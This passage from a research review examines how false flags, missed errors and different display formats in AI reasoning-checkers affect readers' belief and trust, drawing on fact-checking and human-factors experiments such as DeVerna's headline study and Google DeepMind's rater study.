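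A third state, "not checked", would show readers where the software had no basis for a judgment. Some methods, such as FaithSieve, already provide this by reporting inconclusive results. A language model that critiques the whole chain gives no reliable record of which steps it examined, so its developer would have to add separate checks to know which steps to label "not checked".

Many steps would carry this label, since 42% of the sentences in ReasonDiag's test made no checkable claim. Readers might also trust sound steps less if software can't check them. With both stamps in use, people were less willing to share unstamped true headlines than when there were no stamps (35.2% against 40.9%). A council might similarly discount the true sentence that many people are free on Sundays because a solver couldn't prove it. Some readers would still misunderstand the scheme. Pennycook and colleagues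 told participants beforehand that unchecked headlines would have no stamp, but 16% still thought those headlines had been verified. They did not try an explicit "not checked" mark, which might have worked better.

The easiest remedy is to state what share of each type of error the detector finds, such as "This tool finds about 8 in 10 contradictions and 1 in 10 missing steps." Readers could use such numbers directly because recall, unlike precision, does not depend on how common errors are. The developer would have to measure recall separately for each type of error. Recall measured on planted errors may overstate recall on the subtler errors that a good model makes by itself.

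The wording would have to be specific. Clayton and colleagues also tested a general warning about misleading articles, modelled on Facebook's tips for spotting false news. It lowered the ratings of true headlines by 0.12 points and of false ones by 0.08, so it made people more sceptical but no better at telling true headlines from false ones. Similarly, the review by Blanchard and colleagues found that descriptions of where a system tends to fail worked better than general warnings.

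People can doubt that a tool catches everything and still rely on its marks. In the picture experiment, 67.3% of the people who saw only correct labels said they had noticed unlabelled AI-generated pictures, although there were none, yet people in that group relied on the labels. Being asked about unlabelled pictures may have given them the idea.

Lim and colleagues propose showing fewer highlights and letting people read the text unaided before any appear. Readers would then have to judge every passage for themselves at least once. But people who have already formed a view tend to resist correction, so a correct flag may help less if it appears late. Lim and colleagues say the idea still needs testing.

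## What happens to belief and trust when a flag is wrong?

The program flagged the sentence about Dr Hale as an appeal to authority, but the argument is sound. A council that accepts the flag will stop believing that Sunday visitors are mostly families. If the council looks up Dr Hale, it will keep the belief, but may then ignore the program's other two flags, which are right. A council might also conclude that an assistant that reasons so badly shouldn't advise on libraries, and throw out the whole recommendation.

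A wrong flag can change belief in the passage, trust in the flagging software, and trust in the AI that wrote the reasoning. A single wrong flag seldom changes both belief in the passage and trust in the software, because a reader who believes the flag has no reason to blame the software. If an experiment finds that wrong flags barely reduce people's trust in a tool, that may be because people believed the flags.

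### True headlines that an AI called false

Matthew DeVerna, who led the study of PolitiFact claims, also led the most direct test of how readers respond to wrong AI verdicts. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) showed 40 real political headlines, half of them true, to 2,159 Americans. The team preregistered the main analysis. One group said whether they believed each headline, and the other said whether they would share it. Within each group, some people saw only the headlines, some also saw fact checks written by people, some saw a ChatGPT 3.5 fact check under every headline, and some could click to see the ChatGPT fact check.

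ChatGPT was good at recognising false headlines but seldom confirmed a true one.

| Headlines | ChatGPT said true | ChatGPT was unsure | ChatGPT said false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false | 0 | 2 | 18 |

The human fact checks raised discernment, measured as the share of true headlines people believed minus the share of false ones, by 18.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 12.0 to 24.0), mostly by increasing belief in true headlines. People who had to see ChatGPT's checks scored 4.5 points lower on discernment than people who saw none, though this difference could be due to chance (−10.0 to 0.9).

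The damage came mainly from six headlines. Belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT called false fell by 12.8 points (6.9 to 18.7), and belief in the two false headlines that it was unsure about rose by 9.1 points (1.7 to 16.4). Averaged over the 20 true and 20 false headlines, those changes account for about 3.5 of the 4.5 points. DeVerna and colleagues had not planned this breakdown, and with so few headlines, a quirk of one could have shifted the result.

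ChatGPT called 90% of the false headlines false, but also 20% of the true ones, so the verdict "false" was 4.5 times as likely on a false headline as on a true one. An undecided reader who knew those rates and saw that verdict should have lowered their belief that the headline was true from 0.5 to about 0.18. Belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT called false fell much less than that, so many readers seem to have kept their own opinion.

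An "unsure" from ChatGPT was a fairly good sign that a headline was true, because ChatGPT was unsure about 65% of the true headlines and only 10% of the false ones. Participants presumably didn't know that. Their belief may have risen after an "unsure" because of the wording, which was often along the lines of "it is possible that" the event had happened, although ChatGPT had no information about it. A developer who adds a "not checked" mark to reasoning steps should avoid phrases that sound like mild agreement.

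The comparison between human and AI fact checks doesn't show that people trust humans more, because the checks also differed in accuracy, and the researchers named ChatGPT as the source of its checks but did not say who had written the human ones. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reuses the belief data and puts ChatGPT's accuracy at 52%, counting every "unsure" as a mistake. Given that low accuracy, it is unsurprising that people did no better with its advice.

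People who could choose whether to see ChatGPT's verdicts opened about half of them. When ChatGPT correctly called a false headline false, they believed the headline 29 percentage points more often if they had opened the verdict than if they hadn't. They may have chosen to open verdicts on headlines they already found believable, so this difference doesn't show that correct warnings backfired.

ChatGPT 3.5 is now several generations old, and a current model would confirm far more of the true headlines. Wrong verdicts would be rarer, but readers wouldn't necessarily be better at resisting the ones that remain. Wrong flags may be easier to spot on reasoning than on headlines, which give readers much less information for judging a verdict. The sentence about Dr Hale, for example, mentions twenty years of research on library opening hours, so a council member can see a reason to doubt the flag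 without looking anything up.

### Warnings that lower belief in true content

Wrong labels can be deliberate. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite research in which maliciously applied misinformation labels made authentic content seem less credible. Anyone who can attach flags could presumably use them to discredit arguments they dislike, much as climate change deniers accuse scientists of *post hoc* reasoning.

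Even a warning that doesn't identify specific errors can lower belief in true passages. Psychologists call this the tainted truth effect, and first studied it in eyewitness memory. People watch an event, read a description of it, and are then told that the description contains errors. They become less likely to accept its accurate details. The usual explanation is that the warning discredits the source, so people reject whatever came from it. The general warning that Clayton and colleagues tested also lowered belief in true headlines.

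General warnings on chatbot answers may do less harm. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, had GPT-3.5 answer 54 general-knowledge questions correctly, then write two false versions of each answer, one subtly wrong and one wildly wrong. For example, the colour white in one correct answer became "pale violet hue" in the subtle version and "a brilliant shade of neon green" in the wild one. Each of 419 people rated 18 answers, six of each kind. For half of them, every answer came with a note, modelled on ChatGPT's own, that the responses might contain inaccurate information.

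The note lowered the perceived accuracy of both kinds of false answer and did not significantly change ratings of the correct ones. The effect was small, and ratings of the correct answers may still have changed. The result differs from the one on headlines, perhaps because the researchers avoided obscure and political questions. A warning can prompt readers who half-know an answer to think again, but it can only make them more suspicious if they have no idea whether a headline is true.

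A council reading about library loans in another town is closer to the second reader. Many wrong flags on a chain of reasoning could together work like a general warning, since the reader learns that something is wrong but gets little help in finding out what. ReasonDiag's 98 flagged steps in a row are an extreme case.

### Do warnings from AI carry more weight?

People might dismiss a wrong flag more readily if they knew a machine had issued it. Horne (2024), in *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, tested the effect of a warning's source on 2,049 American users of Facebook or Twitter. Each person saw eight posts, four of them false. Depending on the group, the false posts carried no warning or a warning attributed to the platform, other users, fact-checkers or an AI tool.

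All four warnings lowered trust in the false posts, and the AI's warning lowered it slightly more than the others. The difference came from people with little trust in news organisations, who responded significantly more to the AI's warning than to any other. Among people who trusted news organisations, the AI's warning worked no better than the rest. The sample leaned towards distrust, with a median score of −1 on a scale from −6 to 6, which probably helps explain why the AI's warning had the largest effect overall.

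Earlier studies disagree about whether warnings from AI work as well as warnings from fact-checkers. Horne describes one in which fact-checkers' warnings were better at discouraging people from sharing false stories, and another in which the two worked equally well on politically liberal readers. Epstein, Foppiani and colleagues (2021), in *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?*, describe a third study in which fact-checkers had an advantage that disappeared in a follow-up. They suggest that the advantage may have come from people being more familiar with fact-checkers, so the gap might close as people get used to AI. In their own experiment, 1,473 Americans became better at choosing true stories to share when false ones carried warnings from an imaginary system that combined AI with ratings from ordinary users.

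Both experiments show that people listen to AI warnings, but the warnings appeared only on false posts, so the experiments do not show whether people would notice a wrong one. The four mislabelled headlines in DeVerna's experiment suggest that a fair number would not, even when they know the verdict comes from a chatbot.

### Compliance and reliance

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have examined how false alarms affect trust since long before chatbots. They distinguish between compliance and reliance. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, defines compliance as the tendency to take the action an alert calls for, and reliance as the tendency to take no action when there is no alert. A reader using a flagging tool complies by treating flagged steps as suspect, and relies on the tool by skimming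 the rest.

It makes sense to comply with flags if the tool's precision is high, and to rely on unflagged steps if few of them are wrong. A false flag lowers precision, so it should make readers slower to believe flags but not less trusting of unflagged steps. A missed error should instead reduce their trust in unflagged steps.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people behave this way. They had 32 students use a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a gauge that was hard to read. Each trial lasted 30 seconds. In half of the 80 scored trials, the needle drifted outside a safe range, and the students had to press a key as soon as it did. Some students had no help, some had an alarm that was always right, and two groups had alarms that were right in 60% of trials. One of these alarms caught every drift but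 also sounded in 32 of the 40 normal trials. The other never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 drifts.

| Alarm | Precision | Recall | Telling failures from normal trials (d′) | Response time | Tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 3.03 | 0.82 s | 131 |
| Always right | 100% | 100% | 3.20 | 0.42 s | 98 |
| Prone to false alarms | 56% | 100% | 2.04 | 1.91 s | 243 |
| Prone to misses | 100% | 20% | 2.61 | 0.88 s | 182 |

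The statistic d′ measures how well people tell failures from normal readings, regardless of how ready they are to press the key, and higher is better. (The paper's text gives the first two tracking errors the other way round. That would mean the perfect alarm made tracking worse, which contradicts its own conclusion, so it is probably a slip.)

False alarms hurt performance more than misses did. Students whose system was prone to false alarms were worse at detecting failures than students whose system was prone to misses, and took more than twice as long to respond. They also did worse than students with no alarm. When the alarm was correct, they took 1.69 seconds to react, compared with 0.37 seconds in the miss-prone group, apparently because they checked the gauge first. Even so, they went along with 35% of the false alarms.

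Their tracking also suffered when the alarm was silent. The alarm never missed a problem, and the researchers had told them which kind of mistake to expect, so they could have ignored the gauge until it sounded, but they evidently kept checking it. False alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, while misses reduced only reliance. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people come to see the system as error-prone in general.

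Each group had only eight students, one of whom the researchers excluded, and the difference in tracking error between the two faulty alarms was not statistically significant. Later research is mixed. Meyer and colleagues also found that false alarms affect both compliance and reliance, while misses do not affect compliance. Chancey (2016), in *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence*, had 88 people fly a simulated aircraft with alarms that were 90% or 60% reliable. As would be expected of a sensible reader, reliability affected compliance only among people whose alarm was prone to false alarms, and reliance only among people whose alarm was prone to misses.

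Driving studies add to the doubt. According to *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, some simulator experiments found that drivers respond less to collision warnings that are often false, while others found about the same response whatever the false-alarm rate. One found that false alarms helped, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a hazard. False alarms probably still reduce compliance in general, and may also reduce reliance.

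One rule of thumb from these experiments doesn't apply to flags. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports that an automated aid may be worse than none if its reliability is below about 70–75%. Reliability here is the share of all cases the aid gets right. On a chain with 2 wrong steps in 100, a program that never flags anything is therefore 98% reliable. The worked example's checker is about 95% reliable, although three in four of its flags are wrong.

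Nobody seems to have compared checkers of language-model reasoning that tend to raise false alarms with checkers that tend to miss errors. ChatGPT in DeVerna's experiment was a fact-checker of the first kind, since it called four true headlines false and no false headline true, but the researchers measured belief in each headline, not how people's use of the verdicts changed. Reading also differs from watching a gauge, because a reader can take as long as necessary to check a flag and usually has no second task that suffers meanwhile. But many chatbot users want an answer quickly, and checking each flag takes time away from something else.

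### One visible false flag and many unseen misses

The students in the alarm experiment were told at the end of each trial whether they had responded correctly, so they soon found out that the miss-prone alarm missed things, and they went along with only 5% of its misses. Someone reading a chatbot's answer gets no such feedback. A council member may work out within a minute that the flag on Dr Hale is wrong, but may never learn that the program overlooked the £1,200.

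A reader who judges a checker by its false flags will overrate one that rarely flags anything. On the chain of 100 steps, the worked example's checker produces 4.9 false flags on average and leaves 0.4 errors unflagged. A more cautious checker, with a recall of 0.1 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, would produce 0.1 false flags but leave 1.8 errors unflagged, more than four times as many. That reader would prefer the cautious checker and skim the text it left unflagged.

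Höltervennhoff and colleagues provide some evidence that readers overlook errors in labels. Participants who saw only correct labels reported errors almost as often as those who saw mislabelled posts. In the first group, 67.3% said they had noticed AI-generated pictures without a label, compared with 72% in the second. For human-made pictures wrongly labelled as AI-generated, the figures were 48.9% and 52.8%.

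A miss can be obvious, though. If someone on the council notices that the text mentions two librarians and then three, with no flag on either sentence, they may well doubt that the program is useful. A few people in the researchers' focus groups said they would lose trust faster if a plainly AI-generated image had no label. Asked which error was worse, 47.5% of survey participants called them equally bad, 33.6% chose unlabelled AI images, and 17.4% chose wrongly labelled human-made images. Most also expected people to lose trust even if mistakes were rare. These answers concerned a hypothetical case, however, and the same participants kept using labels that were often wrong.

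One visible false flag probably harms trust in the software more than many unseen misses do. The misses may do more harm to the reader, who goes on trusting text that contains errors.

### Does trust in the software recover?

Alarm designers have usually accepted false alarms in order to catch every real danger. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes how they set thresholds so low that the slightest deviation sets off an alarm. Frequent false alarms may then lower people's trust and slow their responses, as with doctors' drug alerts. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect.

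Simple arithmetic shows how much good performance a reader should need to see before trust returns. Suppose someone has checked ten flags and found eight of them right. If the next one is wrong, the share falls from 80% to 73%, and it takes four right flags in a row to bring it back to 80%. To keep the share of right flags at t, a reader needs

> t ÷ (1 − t)

right flags for each wrong one, which is nine if t is 90%. A checker whose flags are right 25% of the time produces three wrong flags for each right one. Trust in its flags should fall towards 25% and stay there, so in that case recovery would be a mistake.

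Readers may lose trust quickly when a flag is wrong. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite research in which people lost confidence faster after watching an algorithm make a wrong forecast than after watching a human make the same mistake. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports that people often underestimate how reliable an imperfect aid is, perhaps because they expect machines to be perfect. If so, telling readers at the start that some flags will be wrong might reduce the initial loss of trust. Höltervennhoff and colleagues also mention a study suggesting that trust can grow again as people get used to a system and adjust their expectations.

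None of this research followed readers of flagged reasoning long enough after a wrong flag to see whether their trust recovered. A developer could find out by adapting the planted-error test for alert fatigue to show some users a false flag early in their sessions.

Recording what people do would be important, because the trust they report only roughly predicts it. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people's ratings of their trust in an automated adviser correlated at 0.45 with how often they followed its advice, so trust explained only about a fifth of the variation in behaviour. They followed the advice on 74.6% of the trials where it was right and 68% of those where it was wrong.

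*Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports a much closer relationship. Its correlations between users' trust in an AI assistant and how often they ignored right advice ranged from −0.74 to −0.90, while those between trust and following wrong advice ranged from 0.50 to 0.78. But those correlations compare averages for each level of trust, which hide differences between individuals. The two results can both be true if trust predicts average behaviour much better than individual behaviour. Either way, a reader who loses trust after a false flag is likely to ignore some correct ones. A developer who weighs the harm from false flags against the harm from misses should count those ignored flags as part of the harm from false ones.

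### Trust in the AI whose reasoning was flagged

How much a flag should lower a reader's confidence in the conclusion depends on how much the conclusion relies on the flagged step. Suppose a proof needs all ten of its steps to be right, and each has a 0.98 chance of being right. If their errors are independent, the proof has about a 0.82 chance of being sound. A flag from the worked example's checker lowers the chance for one step to about 0.75 and for the whole proof to about 0.63. If the flag is false, the reader will trust a sound proof much less, despite having reasoned correctly. In the library argument, Dr Hale's finding supports only one point in favour of Sunday opening, so a council that believed the flag would still have every other reason for a trial.

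Readers may not make that distinction. A few users of the Iffy-Or-Not extension said they had dismissed a claim as false because of a highlight. Software can also spread a flag, as ReasonDiag does when it passes one on to every step that depends on the flagged step. The tainted truth effect also suggests that doubt can spread beyond what was flagged.

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) provides some evidence of how people's trust in chatbots changes when they learn about real errors. It reports a survey of 192 people, nearly all in Germany, Switzerland and Austria, of whom 187 used language models. Asked how hallucinations had affected their trust, 49% said not at all, 20% reported a small loss and 31% a significant one. Some had never heard of hallucinations until the survey showed them an example. One wrote that "now every answer AI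 has ever given me makes me feel insecure".

For that person, a single error cast doubt on everything the AI had said, including the parts that were right. A false flag might have the same effect on a reader who believed it. But half of the participants reported no change, and 11% said they adjusted their trust to the stakes, so most people probably wouldn't abandon a chatbot over one flag. Ryser and colleagues relied on self-reports and recruited partly through their university and LinkedIn, so the percentages may not hold for chatbot users in general.

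No study seems to have settled how a false flag on a correct argument affects belief and trust. Researchers would need to show three groups the same sound chain of reasoning, the first with no flag, the second with a false flag, and the third with a false flag that the software later withdraws. They would then ask each group how much they believe the step in question and the conclusion, and how much they trust the AI. Comparing the third group with the other two would show whether withdrawing the flag restores any lost belief and trust.

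A false flag is misinformation about the quality of an argument, and research on misinformation gives some reason to think that correcting the flag would undo only part of its effect. Clayton and colleagues describe experiments in which warnings reduced the lingering influence of a false report on people's beliefs but did not remove it. The content of the correction may also matter. Epstein and colleagues cite an analysis of many studies in which detailed corrections worked better than brief ones, perhaps because people need another account to replace the false one. However, a more recent experiment found that the style of a correction made little difference.

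Simply removing the flag on Dr Hale would be risky, because a council member who saw it an hour ago may not notice that it has gone. A note saying "Flag withdrawn: Dr Hale has studied library opening hours for twenty years" would restore the reason for believing the sentence. It would also show that the software had made a mistake, so the council member might trust the software less.

Someone also has to discover that the flag was wrong. One of the focus groups run by Höltervennhoff and colleagues wanted artists and other creators to be able to appeal against a wrong label. Creators have good reason to appeal because they have reputations to protect, but a chatbot's reasoning has no such author. The developer could have the model that wrote the reasoning reply to each flag, but a model's defense of a bad step can be as fluent as its defense of a good one, and the reader would then have to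 decide whether the flag or the reply was right.

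## Should a flag show a verdict, reasons or evidence?

A council member who doubts a flag on the library argument can judge it only by what it shows, which may be a verdict, a reason, evidence, a confidence score or some mix of these. Researchers have compared such displays on factual claims and exam problems, but not on fallacies. In the most detailed comparison, verdicts with reasons helped people when the software was right and misled them when it was wrong, while evidence without a verdict was safer.

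### The Google DeepMind rater study

That comparison comes from Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, and they wanted to improve how AI answers are rated. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority label as correct.

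Their AI checker, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained how they related to each claim, and judged the sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common judgement. The confidence score was the share of remaining runs that agreed with that judgement.

The AI checker was right about 87.7% of the sentences. Individual crowd workers without help were right 75.1% of the time. A majority vote among them was more accurate (80.6% in the main text, 84.7% in an appendix), but still less accurate than the AI. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using people's votes on those 280 sentences and the AI's judgements on the rest gave 89.3% accuracy overall.

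The researchers then tested whether AI help would let people do even better on the 280 hard sentences. They divided participants into ten groups of about 72. One group had no help. One saw the AI's search results, and another saw those results plus the quotations the AI had selected as evidence. Six groups saw various combinations of the AI's reasoning, judgements and confidence. The last group saw two full AI outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate.

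| What raters saw | Accuracy on all 280 | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | – | – |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and judgements | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Two opposing outputs | 64.9% | – | – |

These are averages for individual raters, so the 71.3% in the first row matches the earlier majority vote only by coincidence. The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row and means that reasons and judgements together gained about 15 points when the AI was right and lost about 16 when it was wrong.

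The harm persisted when the full output included the confidence score, and when raters saw the judgement and confidence without the reasons. Showing the judgement alone also lowered accuracy on the AI's mistakes, but not significantly. The raters had seen several warnings that the AI could be wrong. The researchers also offered some groups a bonus worth an hour's pay for accurate ratings, but people who saw the reasons and judgements followed the AI's mistakes just as much with the bonus as without it.

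Evidence with search results was the only display that helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that the quotations may be sound even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from them. The advantage is uncertain, though, because the overall gain from evidence had a p-value of 0.023, and if none of the nine kinds of help had any effect, at least one would still produce a p-value that low by chance in roughly one experiment in five. Given how much ratings varied in the other conditions, evidence could also have caused a loss of about five points when the AI was wrong without the experiment detecting it. Every kind of help, including evidence, made raters slower.

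### The gain that faded with practice

The researchers repeated the evidence condition with 264 people, so that each sentence got enough ratings for a majority vote. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Combining these votes with the AI's judgements on the rest of the set gave 91.3% accuracy, two points higher than the combination with unaided raters. That is a fair gain, because the 280 sentences are only 15% of the set and even perfect raters would have brought the total to only about 93.5%.

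But this round was open to people who had already taken part, whereas the unaided votes came from the first round. A later round tested how much practice mattered. Unaided individuals scored 82.7% on the whole set, up from 75.1%, and combining their votes with the AI gave 90.3%, compared with 90.5% with evidence. About half of the two-point gain may therefore have come from practice, as the researchers partly acknowledge.

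Among these practised raters, evidence made no significant difference on the 280 sentences, and the full output with confidence lowered accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%. A council member who rarely checks AI reasoning is probably more like the early raters, and an editor who checks it daily is more like the later ones. The editor may need a flag only to show where to look.

### People who ignore a good prediction

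An experiment by economists at MIT and the University of Pennsylvania seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people gave too little attention to an AI's predictions. In the first stage, 1,501 Americans each judged 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia. Participants saw the probability that each statement was true, as estimated by GPT-4o without web access. The researchers had adjusted the probabilities so that, for example, about 70% of the statements marked 0.7 were true. Participants could search the web and earned 35 cents for every correct answer.

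With GPT-4o's help, people got 73.5% of the statements right, almost the same as GPT-4o alone (73.3%), but not on the same statements. When GPT-4o gave a score of 0.5, where it was least certain, people were right 62% of the time, while GPT-4o alone would have been right only half the time. When it gave less than 0.33 or more than 0.69, people would have done better by copying its answer. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when GPT-4o was certain than when it gave 0.5.

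A second stage compared five ways of dividing the work.

| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People decide and see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People decide and see one of three rounded probabilities | 72.5% |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest without its probability | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest and see its probability | 74.9% |

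Showing people the AI's probability helped when they had to judge every case. When the AI decided the cases it was confident about, showing its probability on the remaining cases added only 0.2 points, which could be chance. Rounding the probability to 0.24, 0.57 or 0.81 did no harm, so a confidence score on a flag probably doesn't need much precision.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the neglect mainly to people's overconfidence in their own judgement. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29% were true. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's distrust of the AI would raise it by only 0.1. Reduced effort seems to have mattered little, because the quality of people's own information hardly fell.

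They also estimated what a better AI would change. With web access, GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, got 86.4% of the statements right. If people responded to its probabilities as they had to GPT-4o's, they would get 83.0% right, which is worse than the AI alone. The best division of labour would still give people about 14% of the statements, but it would raise accuracy only to 86.7%. This forecast is based on the earlier participants' behaviour, so it assumes that people would not learn to trust a better model more.

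### How both results can hold

Readers who follow an AI's verdicts at the same rate in every setting can trust it too much in one and too little in another. Suppose they follow a verdict 80% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. If 90% of the verdicts are right, the readers will be right 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time, and would do better to follow the AI more often. If only 60% are right, the readers will be right 56% of the time, well below the 67% that DeepMind's raters achieved without help.

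The two experiments also used different cases and baselines. The DeepMind team tested help on the sentences where their AI was least sure, and counted harm as a drop below what unaided raters achieved. The MIT participants saw cases across the whole range of AI confidence. Their neglect was measured against what an ideal reader would do with the same number, and most of it appeared where the AI was confident. In both experiments, people outperformed the AI on uncertain cases.

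The format probably matters too. A probability of 0.8 contains no argument, while DeepMind's raters read a fluent explanation with citations. Raters who saw only a judgement were not significantly misled, which fits this, although that result was borderline. But raters who saw a judgement and a confidence score were misled without reading any reasons, so the fluent explanation can't be the whole cause. The findings on effort don't conflict either. On uncertain statements, the MIT participants who saw the AI's probability spent only about a second less than those who didn't, while DeepMind's raters had extra text to read.

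A flag can fall into either setting, and DeepMind's figures allow a rough estimate of the boundary between them. Reasons and judgements did about 7 points better than evidence when the AI was right and about 19 points worse when it was wrong, so they would do better overall only if the AI were right in more than about 74% of cases. They would do better than no help at all above about 53%. These estimates assume that the gains and losses would stay the same on easier sentences, which is unlikely to be exactly true. However, Jain and colleagues found that some fuller displays did better than evidence where the AI was more confident.

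### Arguments for and against the answer

If a one-sided explanation is too persuasive, adding the case against might help. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They recruited high-school graduates, who would understand the subject but seldom be able to solve the problems. Each person judged whether eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 were correct. Four were wrong. Each wrong judgement reduced the person's possible bonus by 25 cents.

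The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. In the table, false trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

| Shown with the problem | Accuracy | False trust | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 53.8% | 47.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 58.3% | 43.9% | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 60.4% | 40.9% | 67.7% | 46.9% |
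| Summary of the chain of thought | 56.2% | 43.6% | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Full chain of thought | 60.4% | 41.9% | 75.0% | 54.0% |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that only the two-sided explanation improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Readers of the full chain of thought were just as accurate, and the gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers was 21 points for both groups. The researchers also write in their introduction that chains of thought and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with showing no explanation, but in their results false trust was highest when people saw only the answer.

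With 25 people per condition, the study is also too small to establish these differences. Each condition produced about 200 judgements, so chance alone could easily move the difference between two accuracy figures by nearly 10 points, and the largest difference in the table is 6.6 points. Two-sided explanations beat one-sided ones by 2.1 points, or about four judgements. The paper reports no significance tests. Reliably detecting a true difference of 6.6 points would take at least 110 people per condition.

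The pattern may still be real, since the one-sided argument increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers. But when DeepMind tested a similar idea, opposing outputs, on more people, it produced the lowest accuracy of the ten conditions. Jain and colleagues think this happened because the display had twice as much text as the next longest one and because they hadn't trained the model to argue both sides.

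Another weakness of the two-sided explanations, which also matters for flags, is that a model required to object will object even to sound reasoning. In the paper's worked example, DeepSeek R1 had solved an integral correctly, and a second model had to write reasons why the answer might be wrong. It wrote that someone might mistake an even function for an odd one or forget a factor of one half. A student could make those mistakes, but neither appears in the solution.

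People's ratings of the explanations were a poor guide to whether they helped readers judge answers correctly. People rated the one-sided argument helpful 83% of the time and the full chain of thought 56.5% of the time. Readers who found a chain of thought helpful accepted the answer in 87% of cases but judged it correctly in only 56%.

### Sources and visible contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ran a larger experiment with 308 Americans. Each person answered eight yes-or-no questions with help from "Theta", a fictional AI whose answers the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT and the search engine Perplexity. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither.

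| Theta's response | People agreed when it was right | People agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With an explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The first row looks odd because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Theta's wrong answers were therefore often ones people already found plausible. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. People agreed with right answers more often than wrong ones only when they saw sources.

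This supports the DeepMind result on evidence, although Kim's participants also saw the answer. However, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the correct answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links and ignored them. Participants chose whether to click, so part of that gap may exist because more careful people clicked. Some participants distrusted answers without links, which would protect them only as long as wrong answers seldom have links.

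Three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is about half. People agreed with the self-contradicting answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. Kim and colleagues had not planted these contradictions, so the comparison rests on three questions that may have differed in other ways. They propose highlighting inconsistencies, which could help a lot because people usually agreed with the wrong answer even when the contradiction was on the screen.

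### What a fallacy flag could show

None of these experiments tested a fallacy flag, so what follows is inference. A fallacy flag would come closest to DeepMind's quotations by giving the critical question the argument leaves unanswered and the relevant words in the text. The library argument shows how such flags would differ from verdicts.

| Sentence | Flag with a verdict and a reason | Flag with a question or quotation |
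|---|---|---|
| (3) Sunday opening caused the rise | Unsupported step: something else may have raised the loans | Were loans already rising before January? Sentence (2) covers only the year after. |
| (4) Dr Hale on Sunday visitors | Appeal to authority: the claim rests on one person's word | Is Dr Hale an expert in this field? The text says "has studied library opening hours for twenty years". |
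| (8) Three librarians | Contradiction | Sentence (1) says two librarians; sentence (8) says three. |

The flag on Dr Hale is wrong in both columns, but the right-hand column includes the words that refute it, so a council member could dismiss it in seconds. If council members saw only the verdict, some would probably believe it, as readers did when ChatGPT labelled true headlines false in DeVerna's experiment. If quotations are still useful when the software draws the wrong conclusion, a question shown with the relevant passage should be too.

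The comparison with DeepMind's evidence is loose, however. DeepMind's quotations came from outside pages, and an ordinary program confirmed that each was word for word. A critical question comes from a model that must first recognise the argumentation scheme, and if it picks the wrong scheme, the question will be irrelevant. Calling a question "unanswered" is also a verdict. A developer could limit this problem by requiring the model to quote the passage that answers the question or report that it found none, and using a program to confirm that the quotation is in the text. In Dr Hale's case, that step might have stopped the flag from appearing.

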